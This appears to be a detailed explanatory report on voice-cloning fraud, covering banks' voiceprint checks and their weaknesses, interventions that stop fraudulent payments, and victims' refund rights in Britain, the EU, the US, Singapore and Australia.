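There are good reasons to think that the crime is uncommon, though. Lloyds argued that fraudsters had easier methods. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, told KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?* that most people have too little of their voice online to attract criminals and too little money to be worth the effort. Cloning from a few seconds of speech has undermined his first reason. The second still holds for a criminal who has to research each victim separately, but the survey calls in Britain collected the voice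 and the personal details together.

Industry figures leave the scale of the threat unclear. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, report a roughly twentyfold rise in synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions in 2024 but give no starting number (*The voice fraud threat to banking*, 2026). They also acknowledge that many institutions still regard the threat as emerging. In early 2025, the trade newspaper American Banker polled 125 executives, and a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes (*Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*). The question covered both voice and video, and included failed attacks.

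### One layer among several

Banks have responded to the journalists' tests by saying that voice is only one of several checks. Lloyds and Halifax, which belong to the same group, both cited their "layered approach" and said that voice checks were safer than questions about personal information. Wells Fargo told KQED that a customer's voice alone will not give access to an account.

The reply has substance when each layer is a separate obstacle. If the checks are independent, a fraudster's chance of getting in is

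$$P(\text{gets in}) = P(\text{passes voice check}) \times P(\text{passes other checks})$$

If half of all fraudsters can pass the bank's other checks, the threshold of 60 in the earlier example would let in a human stranger about once in 1,500 attempts and a clone 44 per cent of the time. If only 1 fraudster in 100 could pass those checks, a clone would get in less than 1 per cent of the time. The other checks therefore provide nearly all the protection against clones.

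A Santander manager told FF News that the bank uses the calling number to identify a customer and the voice to verify them. A fraudster with a cloned voice could defeat that combination by forging the number, unless the bank also checks where the call really came from. In 2023, Lloyds used a date of birth alongside the voice check. Vanguard, an American investment company, has a stronger arrangement because it requires temporary security codes and offers voice verification alongside them.

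Some layers apply only to certain requests. Chase says it may ask further questions depending on what the caller wants, and Schwab (2014) told customers that riskier transactions might still need a PIN. This is sensible, but a caller who passes only the early checks can still do harm. Vahl had recently interviewed a woman who trusted a caller posing as her bank because he knew about her transactions. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to get only a list of recent payments can use that list to pose as the customer's bank the next day.

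The automated lines can do much more than read out balances. Halifax's *Voice ID* lists transfers, bill payments and replacement cards among the services available, but doesn't specify which need a further check. Anyone judging a bank can ask it which services do.

If Voice ID fails, Lloyds can confirm the customer's identity with security questions, so a fraudster may need to pass only one of the two checks. A caller with an 88 per cent chance of passing the voice check and a 30 per cent chance of passing the questions would get in about 92 per cent of the time if allowed to try both. Lloyds still uses the questions it considers weaker than the voice check, though a failed voice check may put the employee on guard.

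The banks have a stronger case when they compare voice checks with questions alone. Criminals can buy dates of birth and addresses, and a voice check stops a stranger who has those details but not the customer's voice. HSBC UK (2020) said that its voice check had prevented £400 million of attempted fraud in 2019 and £208 million between January and October 2020. These totals are generous because they include attempts that would have failed anyway, but they suggest that the software caught many human impostors before cloning became cheap.

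### Late 2026: still enrolling

The institutions that journalists tested have largely kept their voice checks. Lloyds was enrolling customers in November 2026, and Halifax and Chase were earlier in the year. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated that November, still invites Centrelink callers to repeat "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times and says that the system can detect a recording. The Australian Taxation Office also enrols callers, and its *Privacy notice* (2026) says that people who decline must answer a series of questions on every call.

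New Zealand's tax department, Inland Revenue, requires a voiceprint for some of its self-service options, according to its *Verifying your identity*. The trade publication PLANADVISER reports that more American retirement firms have adopted voice technology, and names TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower among the users.

Several of these institutions give customers assurances that voice cloning has made out of date. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* states that "nobody can copy your voiceprint". Fidelity says that a voiceprint cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere. That may be true of the stored file, but a fraudster only needs a voice that scores close enough to it. Lloyds tells customers that their voice is unique, but advises against enrolling if they speak through a speech synthesiser, because some machines share a voice. The warning is correct, and it implies that the check cannot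 be relied on to detect a synthetic voice.

The clearest withdrawal was by a supplier, Amazon. On 20 May 2025 it stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID, a voice check it sold to call centres, and it ended support a year later. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blamed Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, not clones. Amazon recommended a rival, Pindrop, and arranged for call centres to move their customers' voiceprints there, so its exit did not necessarily end anyone's voice check.

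Regulators have left banks to decide whether to use voiceprints. After Cox's test, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Vice that firms must follow the law whatever technology they use. In May 2023 Senator Sherrod Brown wrote to six large institutions about the risk, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Brown expresses concern of AI tricking voice authentication* (2023). Two months later senators urged the Bureau to act on voice cloning, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2023). In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. Chase, Wells Fargo and Schwab, all among the six institutions Brown wrote to, still offered it in 2026.

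British and European payment rules require two factors for many payments, and a bank can count the customer's voice as one of them. The two must come from different categories: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. Santander treats the voice as something the customer is. The rules on refunding unauthorised payments may do more than any guidance on technology to make banks fix their voice checks, since they can leave the bank with the loss.

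### Replacements and the people they shut out

Every replacement for the voice asks the customer to have something, know something or go somewhere, and some customers can't.

| Method | What it adds against a clone | Remaining weakness | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call from inside the bank's app | The caller must have the customer's phone and be able to log in | A thief with the unlocked phone | People without a smartphone or whose registered number is out of date |
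| Passkey, a secret key stored on the customer's device | The customer has no code to read out to a fraudster | Whatever method the bank uses when the device is lost | People without a suitable device |
| One-time code | The caller must receive a message on the customer's phone | The customer may read the code to a false bank caller | People with no signal or a new number |
| Call-back to the registered number | The real customer's telephone must answer | Diverted calls | People who miss the call |
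| Security questions | The caller must know facts about the customer | Leaked personal data | People who forget, or who never knew the answer |
| Branch visit | The customer appears in person with documents | Forged documents | People who live far away or cannot travel |

Calling from the bank's app is probably the best choice for customers who already use it. Halifax tells customers to log in first and ring from their registered mobile (*Call from app*), so callers have proved their identity before anyone hears their voice. Passkeys are strong for similar reasons, though they were designed for signing in to websites and apps. According to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*, Chase has begun using them for signing in and resetting passwords, and is working separately on defences against fake voices on incoming calls.

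Both methods exclude people like Miss P, a Santander customer who has no mobile phone and does not bank online. In April 2025 Santander's voice check rejected her because of crackling on her landline, although it had accepted her the month before. An employee still made a £300 transfer for her. Later that month, after she went to a branch, Santander replaced her voice check with a security code. In July she asked for another transfer and an employee agreed to ring back, but she had switched her telephone off.

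In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6199715*, Miss P complained that the problems had stopped her opening a tax-free savings account in time. The ombudsman disagreed because she had not yet approached the other provider, and he approved the £50 Santander had offered for her trouble. He accepted that banks must provide for customers like her and called telephone banking and branches "regrettably not as efficient".

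Her case also supports the banks' claim about layers. The employee was ringing back to make sure the call reached the customer's registered number, and a cloned voice would not have passed that check. It is unclear from the decision whether a caller who had passed the voice check would also have been called back.

In *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025), New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme considered a man's complaint, made on his wife's behalf, that her bank had begun to require approval through its app for internet banking. The ombudsman found no discrimination because the change applied to everyone, had a security purpose, and left reasonable alternatives by telephone and at a branch.

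That reasoning depends on the alternatives working, and telephone identification did not work for another older customer a month after the decision appeared. In August 2025 a woman whom the ombudsman calls Georgia rang her bank about her statements. Staff had to ask four set questions and could accept only one wrong answer. She failed two of the first three, including one about when she had opened a particular account. She said the experience made her feel like a scammer.

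The ombudsman did not uphold Georgia's complaint, but agreed that few long-standing customers could have answered the question about the account. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) records a suggestion that the bank review its questions with older and disabled customers in mind. One obscure question can make genuine customers much more likely to fail. If a customer has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of four questions, and may miss one, they fail about 5 per cent of the time. If only a fifth of customers can answer one of the four, the failure rate rises to about 22 per cent. A fraudster with a stolen bank file, however, might know the date Georgia was asked for.

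Extra checks annoy other customers too. In a survey described by PCBB (2026), 44 per cent of financial institutions named complaints about stronger verification as a major problem. A bank can limit the annoyance by asking for a second factor only when a caller makes a request that could lead to a loss. It also needs at least two ways to verify customers without a smartphone, such as calling back at an agreed time and asking for a secret number that the customer chose.

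Customers can ask their bank to replace the voice check with a security number or app approval. Lloyds allows this at any time. If the bank already uses security questions when the voice check fails, opting out removes one way for a fraudster with a cloned voice to get in and doesn't add another. This makes most sense for people whose voices are easy to find online. The drawbacks are a slower call and the loss of a check that might catch a stranger who has bought the customer's personal details but not cloned their voice.

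## Stopping the payment

Someone fooled by a cloned voice will not ring back or ask for a code word, but they still have to get the money to the fraudster. At that point a bank, a shop or the police can step in without judging whether the voice is real.

Nearly all the figures on these interventions cover scams of every kind, because the institutions that publish them do not count payments prompted by cloned voices separately. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, sorts authorised payments to fraudsters into eight types of scam, with no category for callers posing as relatives. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 353 "fake friend call" scams in the first half of 2026 but does not record how many used a synthetic voice.

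The results should still carry over to voice-cloning fraud to some extent. A bank that holds a transfer because a customer is sending most of their savings to a new recipient is reacting to the amount and the account, which are the same whether the customer heard a cloned voice or an actor. But a mother who thinks she has heard her daughter crying may resist a warning more strongly than someone buying a car online, and nobody has measured the difference.

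### Who can step in, and for how long

| Route | Who can step in | How long they have |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The victim's bank, then the receiving bank | Seconds on screen, or days if the bank holds the payment; afterwards, until the fraudster moves the money |
| Cash or gold to a courier | Bank staff, gold dealers, the police | From the withdrawal or purchase until the courier leaves |
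| Money wired for collection | The clerk and the transfer company | Until the recipient collects it |
| Gift cards | Shop staff | Until the victim reads out the codes |
| Cryptocurrency | The victim's bank, a crypto exchange, or the operator of a Bitcoin machine | Until the victim confirms the payment; afterwards, only if the coins reach a company willing to freeze them |

In Britain, most of the money that fraud victims send by bank transfer leaves without a bank employee seeing it. UK Finance counted £576.4 million in authorised payments to fraudsters in 2025. Victims sent £301.8 million of this through mobile apps and £35.8 million, about 6 per cent, at a branch.

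Victims have fewer chances to stop a payment made in cash or valuables. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about scams in which couriers collect gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Police in Singapore have seen more handovers of cash, gold and luxury watches, and now train staff at banks and precious-metal dealers to intervene.

A clerk who wires money or sells gift cards may be the only person who sees the victim before the money is gone. In a post collected for *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, an adult child wrote that their mother, who was in her eighties, had wired cash and "no one stopped her or even questioned her". The paper recommends that banks, payment apps and shops add checks before payments that are hard to reverse.

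### Checking the payee's name

Under a system called Confirmation of Payee, British banks compare the name a customer types when setting up a transfer with the name on the receiving account, and show the result before the customer confirms. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that the largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering about 90 per cent of transactions on the two main transfer systems. The regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for missing the deadline, according to its *Fraud victims get £243 million back*.

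The name check works best against a caller who poses as the bank and tells a customer to move money to a "safe account" in the customer's own name. The account belongs to somebody else, so the names don't match. When the caller poses as a relative, the victim expects to pay a stranger, such as a lawyer or a hospital, so the caller can pass the check by giving the account holder's real name. The account holder may be a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account.

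Fraudsters can also exploit the name that a payment service displays. In Singapore they used nicknames on PayNow, a transfer service, to pose as legitimate people or organisations. Banks withdrew the nickname feature for retail customers in June 2026.

### Warnings on the screen

A bank can also show a warning before the customer confirms a payment. UK Finance thinks such warnings and advertising campaigns probably explain why losses to callers posing as banks or the police fell by 18 per cent in 2025, to £55.5 million. These losses were £137.3 million in 2021. But banks introduced other controls over the same period, and UK Finance, as their trade body, has an interest in crediting them. Losses to investment scams rose to a record £221.5 million in 2025.

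National Australia Bank has a more direct measure. Its customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after seeing its warnings, according to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*. The total may include genuine payments, and payments that victims later made by another route.

Customers who see a warning on every payment learn to click past it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that banks could counter this by showing warnings only on risky payments. Only a third of British adults say they read the warnings, according to a survey for an anti-fraud company reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*.

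Researchers have tested warnings in simulated banking apps. Open Banking (2021) describes two online experiments in which people chose whether to make or cancel each of three hypothetical payments. They earned more for making legitimate payments and less for making fraudulent ones, so they had a reason to be careful without cancelling everything. In experiments of this kind, the most effective warnings have appeared only on high-risk payments and included a button to cancel or postpone. Warnings that only describe the risk help less, and their effect fades as people encounter more frauds.

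The participants had only a small reward at stake, and nobody was on the phone telling them to ignore the warning. In a real scam, the caller can say beforehand that a warning will appear and that it is routine. If the bank asks what the payment is for, the caller can also supply an answer that triggers the wrong warning. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, which registers another trial, describes a comparison of general tips, tips about a specific scam and a visual warning, but it also uses a simulated app.

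### Holding the payment

A bank that suspects fraud can delay a transfer while it contacts the customer. British banks previously had to process most payments by the end of the next business day, according to Finextra's *Banks to be given more time to investigate APP fraud*. Since 2024 the law has allowed them up to 72 hours more if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and need the time to contact the customer.

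A three-day delay suits calls impersonating a relative particularly well because the lie rarely lasts that long. The real Ajoy told the Kolkata man the truth soon after the payment, and Del Mastro learned after five hours that her daughter was safe. Victims of investment scams, by contrast, may take an average of 18 months to report them, according to a claims company's case data cited by Frontier Economics, so many would still believe the story when the delay ended.

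The effect of the British power to delay payments is unknown. Banks may use it but are not obliged to, as the Financial Conduct Authority's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) explains. In June 2026 a Treasury minister, asked how often banks had used the power and how much fraud it had interrupted, replied that her department does not collect such data (Parallel Parliament, *Payments*, 2026). Eight payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses on high-risk payments since 2023, but this does not show that the delays work.

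Holds also delay genuine payments, and a buyer can lose a house or car while waiting. Under the British rules, a bank must compensate customers for interest and late-payment fees that a delay causes, according to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*. This gives banks a reason to hold only payments that look risky.

Fraudsters can coach the victim to approve the payment when the bank rings, or ask for the money some other way. British fraud losses through international transfers rose by 40 per cent in 2025, to £69.6 million, and the number of such payments doubled. Cavaglieri, in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, reports for the consumer group Which? that criminals are persuading more victims to approve card payments as controls on bank transfers improve. Holds are only one of those controls, and the rule requiring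 banks to refund many victims has also changed which payments banks watch most closely.

### Questions at the counter

Branch staff can talk to the customer and call the police. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices learn the warning signs of fraud and alert the local police, who can come to the branch while the customer is still there. The protocol began as a London pilot in October 2016, and all 45 British police forces had adopted it by March 2018, according to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*.

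In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to the branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. An employee called the police. The roofers had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside. Officers stopped the van and arrested both occupants. The employee didn't need to know about roofing to see that a second large payment so soon after the first was suspicious.

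UK Finance credits the Banking Protocol with stopping £58.8 million in 2025, from 12,034 emergency calls that led to 136 arrests. That is almost £4,900 per call and one arrest for every 88 calls. The sum is larger than the £35.8 million that victims lost through branch payments that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the protocol may also stop cash withdrawals, which the loss figure leaves out. UK Finance does not publish how many victims bank staff questioned and then let pay.

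A caller can get past a bank teller's questions by telling the victim to give an innocent-sounding answer. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 customers ask to withdraw a large sum in cash and that 10 of them are victims. If the victims answer honestly, perhaps 8 of them mention a relative in trouble, as do 2 genuine customers, so four in five people who give that answer are being defrauded. If callers have told all 10 victims to say "home repairs", and 200 genuine customers say the same, only 1 in 21 people who give that answer is a victim, so it does little to help the teller identify them.

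Brightwell's caller told her to keep quiet at the bank to protect her daughter's credit. Criminals posing as police use a more elaborate story, asking the victim to join an undercover investigation of fraud at the branch. This gives the victim a reason to distrust the teller, whose probing questions then seem to confirm the story.

Some checks work even if the customer lies about why they are paying. If the customer says the money is for a builder, an employee can ask to see the quotation, ring the builder, or notice that the customer is keeping a telephone line open. Banks are also receiving real-time signals from mobile networks through a British project called Scams Signal. In principle, it would be useful to know that a customer was on a long call from an unfamiliar number while making a payment.

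Banks have also set up specialist teams to talk to customers at high risk. Staff told Frontier Economics that "breaking the spell", their term for interrupting the scam and helping the customer think again, is labour-intensive. No published trial appears to have tested which questions work on customers whom a scammer has coached. A bank could run one by giving volunteers a cover story and paying those who convince a trained employee.

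### Locks, limits and trusted contacts

Customers can also choose in advance to make their own money harder to move. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that cannot be transferred digitally until they unlock them. By 30 June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each. The scheme is meant to limit losses if a criminal gets into a customer's digital banking, but it can also slow down a customer who is being pressured over the phone.

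The locks work only if they are inconvenient to remove, because a caller can talk a customer through removing one that takes a minute. Major banks in Singapore have therefore added cooling periods after a customer raises a transaction limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025 they have also blocked or held payments that would take large sums from accounts with significant balances. A fraudster can respond by asking for smaller payments or for money from an account without these protections.

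Alerting a trusted contact breaks the secrecy that callers demand. In the first half of 2026, the board that runs Singapore's compulsory retirement savings began letting members name up to two people who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. If a caller posing as a member's daughter claimed to be in custody, the real daughter, as a contact, could see the withdrawal on her phone and ring her mother. Contacts don't appear to get control of the account, which reduces the harm a dishonest relative could do. But a contact who sees the notice an hour late may be able only to report the theft.

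The Singapore Police Force does not estimate how much any of these measures saves. Losses to all scams there were S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, 17.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, but the country had introduced many measures at once. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8 per cent of cases, up from 78.8 per cent a year earlier.

### Restricting a victim's account

Some victims keep paying after their bank, their family and the police have all told them they are being deceived. Since 1 July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has let the police order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. The order can cover a victim who is likely to send a scammer money, withdraw cash for them or use credit for their benefit, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

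An order stops the victim's banking, cash machine access and credit, except for withdrawals to cover living expenses. It lasts 30 days and the police can renew it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, so it can last about six months at most.

The police have used the power sparingly. They had issued 18 orders by 30 June 2026, while Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of that year alone. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes what happened to the first 12. By mid-February, the police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, two had expired after the maximum five extensions, and nine were still in force. The ministry did not say whether the two people whose orders expired still believed the scammers.

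The main argument against the power is that it stops adults who have broken no law from controlling their own money. Ten of the first 12 people subject to it had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. A member of parliament asked about milder restrictions, such as transaction limits that would let regular bill payments continue. The government decided not to prioritise these because the banks had judged that they would require significant changes to bank systems.

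Restriction orders suit scams that last for months, such as fake romances. A scam in which the caller poses as a relative is usually over within hours, before the police could assess the victim and issue an order. An order to banks also can't stop a victim from borrowing from friends or selling jewellery.

Many victims of long scams will stop once someone in authority tells them what is happening. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million, though that figure depends on how much they would otherwise have sent.

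### Freezing money that has already left

After a transfer has gone, a freeze request like Fideuram's has to catch the money as fraudsters move it through a chain of accounts. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, sends freeze requests to banks in the United States and works with the Treasury's financial crimes network on transfers abroad. If the money has already left the first American account and the team knows where it went, it will also try to freeze the money in the next account, the "second hop".

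In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, which the FBI calls a 58 per cent success rate. In one case, home buyers had sent $449,000 to a fraudster who posed as their lawyers by email. Their bank and their real lawyers had failed to reach the receiving bank, but the team got a reply, and all the money was still there.

The 58 per cent applies only to cases the team took on. The frozen money equals about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime that year. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of those losses, or 37 per cent, but less than 5 per cent of the frozen money was theirs. Until recently, most of the team's cases were frauds on businesses, and the average case in 2025 involved nearly $300,000.

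India has built a recall system for smaller losses. Victims report the fraud online or by calling the 1930 helpline, and the government tries to stop the money before it moves further. Seth reports that by 30 June 2026 the system had helped save more than Rs 11,158 crore (about $1.2 billion) across 3.28 million complaints. That is an average of Rs 34,000 per complaint, about a third of what the Kolkata man lost.

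Seth does not say whether "saved" means that the victims got the money back. The figure is about half of the Rs 22,495 crore that Indians reported losing to cyber-fraud in 2025, but it is a running total that covers more than that year, so it does not give a recovery rate and the true share must be lower.

Other countries' figures show how much the definition matters.

| System | Reported result | What the figure counts | Share of losses |
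|---|---|---|---|
| India's 1930 system, to June 2026 | Rs 11,158 crore "saved" | Not defined by Seth | Below half; exact share unknown |
| FBI Recovery Asset Team, 2025 | $679 million | Money frozen | 58% in its own cases; 3% of all reported losses |
| Singapore police, first half of 2026 | S$97.7 million "recovered" | Money frozen in accounts and crypto wallets, not returned to victims | 24% of all scam losses |
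| British payment firms, first year of the refund rule | 16% of the value of claims | Money that receiving firms sent back to the victim's firm | 16% of the value of claims |

Apart from the FBI's share of all losses, the British figure is the lowest of the three national rates that don't depend on an undefined word, but it counts money that came back. Receiving firms returned something in 28 per cent of claims. The share of value returned was highest, at 19 per cent, for customers of large firms that had belonged to an earlier refund scheme, compared with 5 to 6 per cent at small firms. Frontier Economics suggests that larger firms may spot fraud and contact the receiving firm faster, and notes that a two-hour window for making that contact may have prompted some earlier action.

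The FBI asks victims to contact their bank and also file a report with the FBI, whatever the size of the loss, with full details of the transaction. None of these systems can recover cash that a courier has collected, and Singapore's police describe cryptocurrency payments as irreversible. In the first half of 2026, they froze just over S$8 million of cryptocurrency, while victims sent scammers S$65.5 million in cryptocurrency.

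## Recovering the money

When a bank cannot freeze the money in time, the victim's remaining option is a refund, and the right to one usually depends on who made the payment. If a fraudster moved the money without the account holder's approval, the bank must normally refund it. If the account holder sent it, most countries leave the loss with the victim, however convincing the voice was. Britain is the main exception, and its refund scheme has run long enough to produce evidence.

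### Why it matters who made the payment

A bank balance is money the bank owes its customer, and the bank may reduce it only on the customer's instructions. If a fraudster phones the bank in a customer's voice and orders a transfer, the customer has given no instruction, so in principle the bank still owes her the full balance. But if she orders the transfer herself because a voice like her daughter's begged her to, the bank has followed her instructions and in principle may reduce her balance.

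In 2023, the UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* that a bank has no general duty to question a clear instruction from its own customer. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that Barclays should have stopped the payments. The court left it to regulators, the government and Parliament to decide whether banks should refund such victims.

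A further, practical argument for the distinction is that the bank should pay when a fraudster beats its identity check, because it chose the check, but not when a customer chooses to trust the wrong person with her money. The argument against is that the bank is better placed to recognise fraud, since it sees thousands of cases and a customer may see one. The bank that receives the money may also have had reason to suspect the account for weeks. People who want refunds for deceived customers rely mainly on this point.

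Calls imitating a relative lead to authorised payments, and calls to a bank imitating one of its customers lead to unauthorised ones. Calls imitating the bank can lead to either. The customer authorises the payment if the caller persuades her to move her savings to a "safe account", but not if he persuades her to read out a security code and then makes the transfer himself.

A victim of a false bank call should tell the bank exactly who entered the payment and who approved it, because people deceived by the same lie can have different rights depending on those details.

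None of these rules depends on whether the voice was synthetic, so victims of relative calls, who can rarely prove cloning, can claim on the same terms as someone deceived by a human impersonator. But after a false customer call, the bank may believe that the real customer rang. Banks usually record such calls, so a customer who denies having made one should ask the bank to keep the recording, and should collect evidence of where she was at the time.

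### Britain

Since 7 October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricked into making a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule for Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and the Bank of England wrote a similar one for CHAPS, which people use for large payments such as house purchases. Before that, victims depended on a voluntary code. In 2023 members of the code refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost, and other firms 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics. (The second figure leaves out TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.)

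A claim now goes through these steps:

1. The victim reports the fraud to the firm that sent the money, within 13 months of the payment.
2. That firm normally has five business days to decide, though it can pause the clock while it waits for information.
3. If it accepts the claim, it refunds the loss up to £85,000. It may keep back an excess of up to £100.
4. It recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money.

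Both accounts must be in the UK, and the victim must be an individual, a very small business or a small charity. The scheme does not cover cash, card payments, transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also excludes disputes with genuine traders and transfers between two accounts that the victim controls. It does cover a transfer to a "safe account" in the victim's own name if the fraudster controlled that account.

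A firm can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, as City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* notes. The rules expect customers to pay attention to warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report. The firm has to show that the customer fell far short of this, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. A mother who clicks past a standard warning while listening to what sounds like her daughter sobbing probably has a good claim. Her claim would be weaker if an employee had phoned her, described this exact fraud and urged her to contact her daughter first.

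The firm cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. A customer who was recently bereaved or has dementia should say so in the claim.

Unauthorised payments come under older, more generous rules, which took their present form in 2017. The bank must normally refund the whole sum by the end of the next business day. The £85,000 cap does not apply, and the customer can lose everything only if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

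### The European Union

European Union law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but it gives no general right to a refund for authorised ones. In Ireland, the Central Bank found that authorised payments to fraudsters came to €74.8 million, more than 45 per cent of payment fraud by value, up from 35 per cent in 2024. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reported these findings on 4 December 2026.

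Negotiators for the EU member states and the European Parliament agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation that will give some fraud victims a right to a refund. The right covers "spoofing", which Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* describes as fraud in which the caller impersonates the customer's own payment provider. Consumers must report the fraud promptly to the police and the bank, and they lose the right if they act fraudulently or with gross negligence.

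The refund right covers calls in which the fraudster poses as a bank, where a cloned voice helps least. It does not cover calls in which the fraudster poses as a relative, even if the police can prove that the voice was cloned.

A victim of a call impersonating a relative might still recover something if her bank neglected its duties. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation strengthens payment monitoring and links a failure to monitor to refunds. René Repasi, the Parliament's lead negotiator, similarly said in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* that banks would have to carry more of the burden when they fail to act. But the victim would have to show that her bank had failed, which is much harder than showing that a caller had used the bank's name. The regulation will also oblige payment firms to take part in out-of-court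 dispute resolution if a consumer chooses it.

None of this is in force yet. In April 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* expected the regime to start by late 2027. But the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position only on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Parliament then had to approve that text before the EU could publish it. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, says the measures will apply between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the EU publishes the regulation at the start of 2027, the refund right will probably begin in the second half of 2028.

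### The United States

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, protects people only against unauthorised transfers, which it defines as transfers that somebody else starts without actual authority and that do not benefit the consumer. If a criminal uses a lost or stolen card or code, the customer is liable for at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. If she tells it later, her liability can reach $500, with no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. Carelessness does not raise these limits.

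The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation E, has treated a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a code and then moves the money himself. If the customer sends the money herself, the transfer is authorised and Regulation E does not cover her loss.

When a fraudster phones a bank posing as a customer, recovering the money is less straightforward in the United States than in Europe. Regulation E excludes wire transfers. It also excludes transfers that a customer arranges in a telephone conversation with the bank, unless they fall under a written plan for recurring telephone transfers. It may therefore not cover a transfer that a fraudster arranges by phoning a bank employee, in which case state commercial law decides who bears the loss. That is generally the bank, unless it followed a security procedure that the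 customer had agreed to and that was "commercially reasonable". Journalists have passed voiceprint checks with clones, so a court may have to settle whether such a check on its own still meets that standard.

Attempts to widen Regulation E have mostly failed. In 2022 the Bureau considered new guidance that would have made banks refund more scam victims, but did not issue it. In 2024 Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have covered customers whom a fraudster had tricked into paying and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. The bill expired when that Congress ended. In December 2024 the Bureau sued three large banks and the operator of Zelle, a popular American instant-transfer system, over fraud on the network, but dropped the case three months later.

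In 2023 Zelle's operator changed its rules so that member banks refund some customers who paid a caller posing as a bank, a government agency or a company they already dealt with. Like the European right, the new rules cover callers posing as a bank but not callers using a relative's cloned voice.

American victims should still report the fraud to their bank. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), the recovery rate was 22 percentage points higher among victims who told their bank than among those who reported elsewhere. Reporting may not explain the whole difference, because people who paid by card, or whose money left without their approval, have stronger rights to a refund and more reason to call their bank.

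### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers only fraud in which the victim enters account details on a fake website and the fraudster then takes the money. The bank pays if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending an alert about an outgoing payment. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company did not, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments the victim made herself and cases in which she gave her details over the phone, so it offers almost nothing to victims of voice-call fraud. For other unauthorised payments, liability under the central bank's guidelines depends on whether the bank or the customer was at fault.

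Australia has chosen to penalise firms that fail to prevent scams instead of requiring automatic refunds. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams once the government has brought their industry under it. Victims can claim compensation if a firm broke a duty that applied on the date of the payment, and can take their complaint to the financial ombudsman. For unauthorised payments, most banks follow an older code that entitles customers to a refund if they did not contribute to the loss.

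### One loss of £12,000 under each set of rules

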